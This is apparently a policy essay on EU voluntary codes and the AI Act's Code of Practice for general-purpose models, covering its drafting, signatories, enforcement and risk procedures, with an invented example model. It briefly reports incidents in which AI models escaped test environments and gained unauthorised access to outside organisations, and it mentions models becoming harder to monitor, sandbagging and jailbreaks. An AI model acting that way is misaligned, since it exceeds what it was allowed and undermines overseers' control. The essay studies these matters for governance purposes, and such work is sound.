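The Belgian data protection authority approved the EU Cloud Code of Conduct in May 2021 for companies that store or process data on their customers' behalf. A provider signs up a particular cloud service, not the whole company. SCOPE Europe, the accredited monitoring body, checks the provider's evidence before listing the service as compliant, and keeps checking afterwards. Each listing has one of three levels, depending on how far independent certificates or audits support the provider's own evidence.

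Few industries have adopted codes of conduct under the GDPR. The regulation began to apply in May 2018, and the first two EU-wide codes, both for cloud services, came only three years later. Many industries probably find a code not worth the effort and expense, because an association has to negotiate the text with regulators and pay for a monitor, and its members still get no presumption that they comply with the GDPR.

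### How the codes compare

Independent experts drafted the GPAI Code, whereas companies or their associations usually hold the pen.

| Type of code | Who drafts | Who approves | Who monitors | Legal effect | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform codes before 2025 | Companies, with the Commission's encouragement | Nobody formally | The Commission, with outside help | None of its own | No penalty under the code |
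| DSA code of conduct | Companies and other signatories | The Commission and the board of national regulators endorse it | Independent auditors and the Commission | Benchmark for reducing systemic risk | DSA duties remain; an unexplained refusal can count against the company |
| GDPR code of conduct | Trade associations and similar bodies | A data protection authority | An accredited private body | Helps show compliance; can affect fines | GDPR duties remain; the company loses this evidence |
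| AI Act code for GPAI models | Independent experts, with providers and others consulted | The Commission assesses whether it is adequate | The AI Office | Helps show compliance, without a presumption | The provider must show compliance another way |

The most important difference in the table is in monitoring. Large platforms must pay for an independent audit of their commitments every year, and a GDPR code for companies cannot operate without an accredited monitor. The AI Act requires neither for its code, so the AI Office is mainly responsible for checking whether signatories comply.

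### Does a voluntary code need a binding duty behind it?

Critics of the disinformation code say it could never work on its own. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group in Brussels, points out that when a platform withholds data or reports selectively, "there is little the Code can do". X's experience supports their case. It left the code without penalty in 2023 but was still bound by the DSA, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under that law for poor advertising transparency and for misleading users with its verification badges.

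The hate speech code is a partial counterexample. The removal rate rose from 28 to 72 per cent years before the DSA existed. But the companies had other reasons to act. The posts were already illegal under national criminal law, and a platform that knowingly left illegal content up could lose its protection from liability. In 2017 Germany passed a law that allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to deal with such content. Jourová also warned that the Commission could consider "additional measures if efforts slow down", according to IAPP's *Monitoring report finds tech companies responding to flagged content*. Nobody can separate the code's effect from that of all this pressure. At most, the episode suggests that a credible threat of law can achieve some of what a law would.

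A binding duty does not guarantee a strong code either, as platforms showed in January 2025 when they cut their fact-checking commitments. At about the same time, they chose to bring the hate speech code into the DSA, which Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* found paradoxical. The difference makes sense given the duties behind the two codes. The DSA already requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content, so a promise to review hate speech quickly adds fairly little. But most disinformation is legal, and the duty to reduce "systemic risks" leaves a company plenty of room to argue that it can do without fact-checkers.

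A voluntary code therefore needs a binding duty behind it to work, and how specific that duty is also matters. Article 55 of the AI Act is binding, but its wording on systemic risk is about as general as the DSA's, so AI companies have similar room to argue about what it requires. But they have less freedom to pick individual measures, because the GPAI Code asks them to accept or reject whole chapters.

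### Do the indicators measure results?

EU DisinfoLab also complains that the disinformation code's indicators measure activity instead of impact. Platforms count the posts they delete, the labels they add and the accounts they ban. Stopping ten harmful incidents is a much better result if there were only ten than if there were a hundred. The group would prefer to know whether the people behind disinformation lose reach, revenue and influence.

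The criticism applies to most of the 2019 figures, including Facebook's 2.19 billion fake accounts. But activity figures can still be useful. According to Democracy Reporting International, the code's reports were the only source of numbers on how many researchers had asked platforms for data under one of the DSA's access rules and how many the platforms had turned down.

It helps when companies do not do the measuring themselves, but that does not solve the problem. Under the hate speech code, the European Commission designed the test and outsiders collected the data. Even so, the removal rate covers only the posts that the testers happened to report. It does not measure how much hate speech people see, and the Commission warned against reading it that way.

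TikTok's results varied widely with the sample of decisions examined. In late 2025 it had the highest removal rate for ordinary users' reports in INACH's figures, at 62 per cent. But when Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, reviewed TikTok decisions to leave up reported hate speech, it overturned 83 per cent of them, the worst result of any platform assessed. *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* (Davies, 2026) reported these figures, which cover the year to March 2026. The appeals centre sees only decisions that somebody has challenged, so its rate is a poor measure of TikTok's ordinary moderation, and the monitors' results depend on what they choose to report.

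One early study came closer to measuring a result. Researchers working for the Commission followed about 175 prolific "haters" on Twitter, who had posted 60,000 hateful tweets in 2016. By 2018 the figure had fallen to 7,400, according to the European Commission, but some of these people may have opened new accounts or moved to another site. Similarly, if an AI company reported how many dangerous requests its model had refused but not how many it had answered, a regulator could not tell whether the model had become safer.

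### The case for speed and flexibility

Defenders of the codes reply that legislation would have taken much longer. The first hate speech test produced results about six months after the companies signed. The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, but its rules did not apply to the largest platforms until August 2023. The disinformation code was also easy to adapt. In June 2020 the Commission asked the code's signatories for monthly reports on false information about COVID-19, without having to change any law. Thierry Breton, then internal market commissioner, called the code an example of how public institutions can work "more efficiently with tech companies", according to EEAS's *Disinformation*.

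A code can also cover services that a statute mostly does not. WhatsApp and Messenger accepted measures against misinformation, such as limits on forwarding messages, although private messaging falls largely outside the DSA. Codes can build working relationships between platforms and campaign groups too. In Michalon's surveys, about two thirds of the campaign groups said the hate speech code had significantly or considerably developed their relations with platforms, even though many of them doubted its test results.

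The European Commission's *Study for the Assessment of the Implementation of the Code of Practice* (2020) concluded that the disinformation code had produced positive results. It relied partly on a consensus among those consulted that the code was needed, which is weaker evidence than a fall in disinformation would have been.

The argument from speed is convincing for a code's first version, but less so for the later work of making its promises precise and checking them. The disinformation code had no detailed indicators for almost four years and no compulsory annual audits for nearly seven. Its flexibility let the Commission add COVID-19 reports within weeks, but also let Google drop fact-checking.

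## How was the Code written, and how well does it fill the gap?

Speed was also the main attraction of a code for AI models. The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators hurried to add one. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to apply the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI once the Commission had adopted an implementing act. The European Parliament wanted specific duties for "foundation models" in the law itself, plus a regular dialogue between the AI Office and developers, but neither institution proposed a code of practice.

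### Where the idea came from

The idea seems to come from a paper that France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023, during the final negotiations on the Act. The three governments did not want to subject foundation models to "un-tested norms". They suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", along with compulsory model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities and limits. European standards could complement these later.

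The negotiators met in private, so the link between this paper and Article 56 is inferred, though the inference is fairly safe. The three governments got only part of what they wanted. Legislators wrote binding duties into Articles 53 and 55 and kept the code as a temporary way to show compliance with them. "Mandatory self-regulation" describes the result quite well, since providers must prove compliance whether or not they sign the Code.

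### Ten months of drafting

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, nine months after the law entered into force. European standards often take up to three years, and technical ones can take longer (Farrell and Emborg, 2025). The AI Office therefore invited participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and received about 430 responses to its opening consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary, held online on 30 September.

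The AI Office set up four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce them, and companies' internal governance. The Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the text without pay. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Most worked at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford, Oxford and the University of Montréal. Only the chairs responsible for copyright were lawyers.

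In each round the chairs published a draft, collected written comments, held meetings and rewrote the text. The text changed a great deal over the rounds.

| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages, now with commitments, measures and performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents with 18 commitments, 16 of them on systemic risk |
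| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters with 12 commitments, 10 of them on systemic risk |

The final version came out almost ten weeks late, but the Commission and the AI Board still published their adequacy assessments on 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply.

The AI Office had planned to appoint a chair to keep the whole text consistent but never did, and the chapters read like the work of separate teams. The transparency chapter is built around a form for documenting a model, the copyright chapter uses dense legal language, and the safety and security chapter is a long technical text on risk management.

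### Experts with a pen and companies with an exit

The convenor of a CEN-CENELEC standards working group prepares the drafts but must also find consensus, which standards bodies define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group concerned. The Code's chairs did not need consensus, so they could adopt text that most participants opposed, and in some cases they did.

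Suppose a draft gives outside testers 20 working days with a model before its release, and most large developers object that this is too long. In a standards committee, the convenor would probably have to shorten the period until the objections stopped. The Code's chairs could keep the 20 days, but the developers could then refuse to sign, and a code without signatories would be of little use. The chairs also needed the Commission and the Board to find the Code adequate.

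The chairs therefore had more freedom than a convenor while drafting, but at the end they had to satisfy both companies and the authorities. Companies signed the Code and the authorities approved it within about three weeks of publication. That would hardly have been possible if the final text had surprised either group, so the chairs had probably already taken account of what each would accept.

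This method was much faster than consensus drafting. The chairs needed just over nine months from the first plenary, whereas the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems came out more than three years after the Commission's request. But it produced weaker agreement. A company that accepted a standard after arguing over it for years has less reason to complain about the result than one that was given a finished text and three weeks to decide.

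### Who signed

By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Europe's Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Many of the others are small firms that do not develop frontier models, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how much of the frontier the Code covers. Farrell and Emborg put the number of companies with models above the 10^25 threshold at 11 worldwide. They found that most developers of the most advanced models had signed, but that Meta and companies based in China had not.

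Meta publicly refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions overreach.

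The Commission accepted xAI's partial signature and said the company would have to show compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by other means. The legal basis for this is weak. Article 56(7) allows a provider whose models pose no systemic risk to limit itself to the duties in Article 53, but xAI declined the chapters on those duties. A company that signs one chapter of three arguably cannot rely on the Code at all, unless the Code is really three separate codes. Nobody has much reason to take the question to court, because the Commission's approach gives providers more choice.

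### Did providers have too much influence?

Providers had closer access to the chairs than anyone else. They had their own workshops in the drafting rounds, while civil society organisations had one separate workshop and otherwise met the chairs mainly in plenaries, where few participants could speak. The chairs could hold further meetings with anyone who asked.

Article 56(3) partly supports this arrangement, since it provides for the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up a code, whereas civil society, academics and other experts "may support the process". Providers are also the only companies that can sign the Code, and they know best how their models work. This is a good reason to ask them whether a test is feasible, but a much weaker reason to give them extra chances to argue about how strict the rules should be, because their interest there differs from the public's.

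Critics also complained that the text became weaker from draft to draft. In March 2025, MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft made it voluntary to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final Code omits the second draft's performance indicators, although the Commission had found the lack of such indicators to be one of the main faults of the first disinformation code. The number of commitments on systemic risk also fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final version, but this proves little, because drafters can merge commitments without dropping anything.

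Leading MEPs viewed the final version more favourably, describing it as "a compromise that retains core protections" despite intense lobbying and time pressure. The Parliament had no formal role under Article 56, but the drafters had consulted it in every round, which may have helped.

### Who is responsible for the text?

Nobody voted on the Code. The AI Office chose the chairs, wrote the consultation questions and gave legal advice. It also added a box to the second draft suggesting that some passages on systemic risk might belong in its own guidelines instead. The chairs wrote the text, providers decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the Board decided whether it was adequate. This division of roles makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible for a particular clause.

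Member states had little influence on the drafting. The AI Board set up its steering group on general-purpose AI only at the end of 2024, after work had begun, and no national AI authority was operating in time to contribute.

The chairs cannot easily explain why the text changed, because they signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. Outsiders can see whether a safeguard was removed between the third draft and the final Code, but they may have to wait years to learn why.

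Two public authorities, the Commission and the Board, examined the finished Code and took responsibility for calling it adequate, which gives it more democratic backing than a purely private standard would have. But the Commission's own AI Office had helped produce the text, and the two authorities had three weeks to assess it.

### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Meta's complaint has some basis in the text. For example, Article 55 requires a company to evaluate its model but does not require external evaluators, whereas the Code provides for them in some circumstances. The usual reply is that the Code is voluntary, so Meta can use other methods.

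This answers the legal objection but not the practical one, because the Code remains the Commission's reference point for companies that have not signed it. Article 55 is also so vague that it is hard to prove the Code overreaches. A code that repeated "state of the art" without explaining it would stay within the Act but be useless to providers.

The Code does not include the template for the summary of training content, although Article 56(2) lists that summary among the matters for a code. The AI Office wrote the template itself and presented its early ideas to participants only once. Every provider must use the template, whether or not it has signed the Code. When enforcement began, this form was one of the first things the AI Office checked.

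### Running the Code

The AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026). The Taskforce is meant to help signatories apply the Code consistently, and it can deal with practical questions much faster than revising the Code could. It also gives companies another place to discuss with their regulator what their own commitments mean, so the concern about privileged access applies here too.

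A review of the Code is due at least every two years, so the first is due by mid-2027. This schedule is faster than the usual five-year review cycle for European standards, but still slow for a technology whose leading models change several times a year.

The AI Office is still working out how qualified and independent external evaluators must be, and the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on the subject. Until the AI Office settles these requirements, a signatory that hires an external evaluator cannot be sure that the office will accept the choice.

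Supervision also requires enough staff to check the work of companies that employ thousands. Farrell and Emborg reported that academics, civil society groups and experts involved in the drafting argued in 2025 that the AI Office's safety and compliance units needed almost three times their mid-2025 staff to enforce the Code properly. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

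### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026, shortly after two security incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who steered the Act through Parliament, called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

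The AI Office opened three channels for outside information. Anyone can submit a complaint, downstream providers can report a model provider they think is breaking the rules, and people who work with AI companies can report problems in confidence. These channels could be useful, because a regulator with so few staff is unlikely to notice most breaches by itself.

The first round of formal requests almost certainly began on 24 August, although accounts give different dates. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents,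 l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) followed on 1 September, and later reports mention October. These later dates reflect either news coverage or further requests.

In one of the two main parts of the August requests, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of these developers, so not all of them received a request.

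The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the training summary or had not answered its informal questions. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), several Chinese companies also received binding requests. The AI Office is therefore scrutinizing these companies even though they have not joined the Code.

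The published accounts sort the recipients by the kind of model they offer and how forthcoming they had been, not by whether they had signed the Code. According to Mätzler, the AI Office seems to expect every recipient by now to have worked out which duties apply to it, written its documentation, appointed a representative if it needs one, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55.

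The last expectation goes a little further than the law, which requires compliance with Articles 53 and 55, not with the Code's chapters. If Mätzler's description is accurate, the AI Office is using the Code as a checklist for everyone, much as companies that refused to sign had feared. Without a standard, the AI Office has no obvious alternative.

Companies must answer these requests. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

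### What happened to OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies had signed the whole Code and had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relied on reporting by Euronews. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October. That may be when they became public, since Virkkunen named the two companies in an interview that month.

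In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts had discussed the same problem on 9 October, at a special meeting the Commission called about loss of control over models.

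Both companies have faced close scrutiny despite signing the Code, though signing may have made these exchanges friendlier. Under the Code, signatories promise to send the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk before releasing it, yet officials still had to ask basic questions about containment and outside testing. The reports may have been too thin, or the AI Office may have wanted to check what they contained.

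Several campaign groups, two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a related problem in an open letter that Uuk summarised. The most demanding duties rest largely on what providers declare about themselves, so the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, for example on computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Their point about verification is strong, because the Code can oblige a company to report a test, but somebody outside the company has to be able to repeat the test to verify the result.

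In early December Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

Any such case would raise a difficult legal question, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers think the Commission therefore has no power to act on them. But Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

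The Commission's guidelines support its position because they call for risk assessment from the start of pre-training, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds the courts. As signatories of the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to manage risks during development as well as after release. If the courts decide that the exemption covers their tests, the Commission could not fine them for breaking that promise, because it can fine companies only for breaching the Act.

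## How does the Code turn systemic-risk duties into procedures?

Article 55 states the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in one clause. The Code spends most of a chapter on it, with ten commitments, a glossary and four appendices. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the chapter in full. In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk, which helps to explain how much work they ask of each one.

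Eight of the commitments form a cycle. A company writes down how it will manage risk, identifies the risks of a particular model, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, adds safeguards and reports to the AI Office. It also assigns people to these tasks, and repeats the work when the model or the risk changes. The other two commitments, on cybersecurity and serious incidents, apply in parallel with this cycle.

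An invented model, Larch, can show how much of this the Code specifies. Its developer plans to train it with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold for systemic risk, and worries most about cyberattacks. "Choice 1", "choice 2" and so on mark the points where the developer sets a value itself.

### Writing the framework

Each signatory adopts a Safety and Security Framework, its general rulebook for managing systemic risk. The framework must explain when the company will run quick tests during a model's life, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will add as risk grows, and who is responsible. It must also include the company's estimate of when it will have a model more dangerous than any of its existing ones. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, as long as the company states its assumptions.

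The company must approve the framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. If Larch's developer notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans a September release, its deadline is 29 March. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a sample framework with notes on which parts the Code requires. METR reads Commitment 1 as requiring a company to describe how it will carry out Commitments 2 to 6. It also points out that the framework must be "state-of-the-art", a demanding standard that the glossary defines as the forefront of the field, beyond "best practice". Best practice means whatever providers of these models accept as working best.

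A company that only copies its competitors' best accepted methods does not meet the Code's requirement. If every signatory complies by using better methods, those methods become best practice and the requirement rises again. This is a clever way to keep a voluntary code up to date, but a poor basis for a standard, because a laboratory needs to know what to do when it runs a test.

### Setting the risk tiers

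The framework's most important part is its risk tiers, the levels of danger at which a company promises to do more. Under Measure 4.1, the company must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For some risks, the company may use other criteria if tiers do not fit, but not for the four risks that the Code names, which include cyber offence.

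Larch's developer defines its tiers by the share of fifty staged exercises in breaking into computer networks that a model solves. Tier 1 is up to 30 per cent, Tier 2 is more than 30 and up to 70 per cent, and Tier 3 is anything higher (choice 1). The developer will release a Tier 1 model with ordinary safeguards and a Tier 2 model only if the safeguards stop at least 95 per cent of attempts at misuse, and it will not release a Tier 3 model (choice 2). During training, it will run a quick automated test every time the total compute used doubles (choice 3).

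Another company could set the Tier 3 threshold at 90 per cent and rely on the same measure. Both companies would have to justify why their tiers keep the risk acceptable, but the Code never defines acceptable risk. Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide what is acceptable, so the meaning depends on each company's own framework.

### Identifying the risks

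Every signatory must consider four specified risks for each model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to design or obtain a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
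- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

A company must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code adds examples, such as major accidents, threats to privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The company then checks whether each risk it has identified fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, including whether it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The appendices list possible sources of such risks: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors, such as the number of users and the tools a model can use.

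Larch's developer might list discrimination as a candidate risk and then drop it, arguing that much weaker models also discriminate, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. Someone could reply that a more capable model takes over more decisions and so discriminates on a larger scale. The Code structures this argument but does not settle it. Risks to fundamental rights, which MEPs had wanted the drafters to protect, are the most likely to be dropped at this step because few of them began with frontier models.

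For each remaining risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might come about. The Code asks only for an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes some common methods that companies already use in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). They make assumptions about the tools, skills and resources of attackers, who range from novices to advanced hacking groups. Companies typically begin with the worst outcomes and may study past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017.

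Larch's developer imagines five criminals of moderate skill who use the model to shut down a regional electricity company (choice 4).

### Analysing a risk

The company next gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as research papers, incident databases and expert interviews. It tests the model, traces how the risk could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. After release, it monitors how people use the model.

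Appendix 3 contains the rules for testing before release. A test needs internal validity, so that its result is accurate in the test setting, and external validity, so that the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the result. Testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means technical work to draw out a model's full abilities. They may need to give the model extra computing power, better tools or further training, and they must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly.

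These rules go well beyond Article 55. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the company's scenario. Almost any attacker would add a command line and try again, so the team in the earlier example that tested a model's hacking ability with a plain chat window and a single attempt would clearly fail. Testers must also give the model the tools it will have in its expected products.

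But the company writes the scenario, so it influences how hard it has to test. A scenario with five moderately skilled criminals requires less demanding tests than one with a foreign intelligence service. The requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation limits this effect, but it doesn't specify a number of attempts or hours. Larch's developer chooses its fifty exercises, a command line and a hundred attempts at each exercise (choice 5).

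Under the Code, the team that runs the tests needs technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. A doctorate or three years of relevant work would indicate such expertise. The team should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code considers at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than a model already considered safe or the company fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the missing outside test as an added uncertainty.

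Larch's own testers get it to solve 52 per cent of the exercises. An outside team gets 58 per cent.

The developer uses these results to estimate the chance of a successful attack on an electricity company at 1 to 3 per cent a year, with damage of €200 million to €1 billion. The expected damage is therefore between €2 million and €30 million a year (choice 6). The developer could instead have written "moderate", because the Code accepts a one-word score, a matrix or a full probability distribution, provided that the method is state of the art. An official who receives "moderate" from one company and a range in euros from another cannot compare them.

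After release, companies must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to any chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers. As long as the evaluators follow certain rules, the company may not sue them for publishing what they find, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. The Code requires an "adequate" number of evaluators but gives no figure. The AI Office has since encouraged companies to use their own data as well. At a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026, it presented how analysing real use can complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

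### The shortcut for similar models

A company can skip parts of this work for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Suppose Larch's developer later releases a smaller version, Larch Mini. Mini qualifies if it scores no higher than Larch on general and risk-specific benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer foresees no materially different scenario or other reason for greater risk. The developer then doesn't have to find external evaluators for Mini or update Mini's report every six months.

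Usually the reference model must have gone through the full assessment. But any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also be used as one, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code therefore accepts these older models as safe largely because nothing has gone badly wrong with them. The exception matters less each year, because new flagship models easily outscore those of mid-2025, but companies can still use it for small and cheap models.

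### Deciding whether to proceed

The company compares its results with its tiers and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for weak testing, and for safeguards that fail or that users get around. The Code sets no minimum size for the margin.

Larch's developer takes the higher of its two scores, 58 per cent, and adds a margin of 10 percentage points, which the company alone chose (choice 7). The result is 68 per cent, so Larch is in Tier 2 and may go on the market with strong safeguards. With a margin of 15 points, the result would be 73 per cent, and the developer's own framework would forbid the release.

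Under the Code, a company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the company can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. This applies during development too, so a company cannot keep training a model with unacceptable risks merely because it has no customers yet.

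Some frameworks include a "marginal-risk" clause, an exception for cases where a company considers pushing its capabilities further because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. CADE reports that at the July meeting, the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

This is a notable concession, since Measure 4.2 contains no exception for competition. A company can argue, sometimes correctly, that its own model adds little risk because a rival already sells the same dangerous capability. But two companies could each make this argument about the other and both end up below the standard they had set themselves. It is also unclear who decides that circumstances are exceptional, though the company will make the initial decision.

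### Adding safeguards

Commitment 5 has a single measure, which requires appropriate safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" when people try to defeat them, for instance by jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The measure's optional examples include cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages.

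Larch's developer trains the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, filters its output, and gives only vetted security firms access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. The developer hires specialists to attack these safeguards 2,000 times, using methods the developer selects (choice 8). The safeguards stop 1,940 attempts, or 97 per cent, which meets the developer's own minimum of 95 per cent. If criminals with about the same skill made 10,000 attempts, about 300 would succeed.

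The Code also requires companies to consider how they release a model. If the developer let people download Larch's weights, users could remove the filter and train away the refusals, which would make the 97 per cent figure largely irrelevant.

### Reporting to the AI Office

Companies must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day they release a model. They can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office believes they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report first. The full report describes the model and its intended behaviour, the risks the company found, how it tested for them, the results, the safeguards and the reasons for proceeding. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did to get its score. If no external evaluator took part, the company must explain why.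 Smaller companies may give less detail.

The report must also name conditions under which the reasons for proceeding would no longer hold. Larch's developer names two (choice 9). The first is a later test score above 60 per cent, which with the margin would put the model in Tier 3. The second is any publicly known way round the filters that the developer cannot close within a week.

The Code lets a company release its model on its own judgement, and the AI Office does not have to approve the report first. The Office can still demand more information or use its powers under the Act.

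For its most capable models, a company must send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. It must update the report sooner if something seriously weakens the case for release, such as a serious incident or the model gaining access to new tools. If the company itself makes such a change to the model, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before putting the changed version on the market.

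Commitment 10 requires companies to keep detailed records about the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. It requires much less disclosure to the public. Companies have to publish a summary of their framework and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Who is responsible inside the company

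Commitment 8 divides the work of managing systemic risk into four responsibilities. A board committee or an independent body oversees how the company manages risk. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the company's risk management works.

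A company that allocates the four responsibilities in this way, as appropriate to its risks, counts as fulfilling Measure 8.1. This is one of the chapter's few safe harbours, meaning specified steps that are enough to comply with the Code, though not necessarily with the Act. Companies must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Signs of this include staff who are comfortable raising concerns and managers who do not retaliate against those who do.

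The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) addresses how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, the Code's most detailed measure on company organisation, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. The report, which appeared 15 months after the Code, compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist. Standards committees know how to close this kind of gap in guidance because they can borrow solutions from other industries.

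### Keeping the rules up to date

At least once a year after a model's release, a company must check whether its framework still suits its models and the ones it expects to have over the next 12 months. It must also record any times it broke its own rules, and why. It must list the changes in each new version of the framework.

The Code is harder to change. According to the European Commission, the AI Office can issue guidance on the Code's concepts, but signatories have to sign any revised text again and can withdraw at any time. If a revision set the Tier 3 threshold at 50 per cent for everyone, a company that preferred 70 per cent could decline to sign.

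### How two companies fill in the same measure

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its framework under the Code and also serves as its framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI said when it published the document that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

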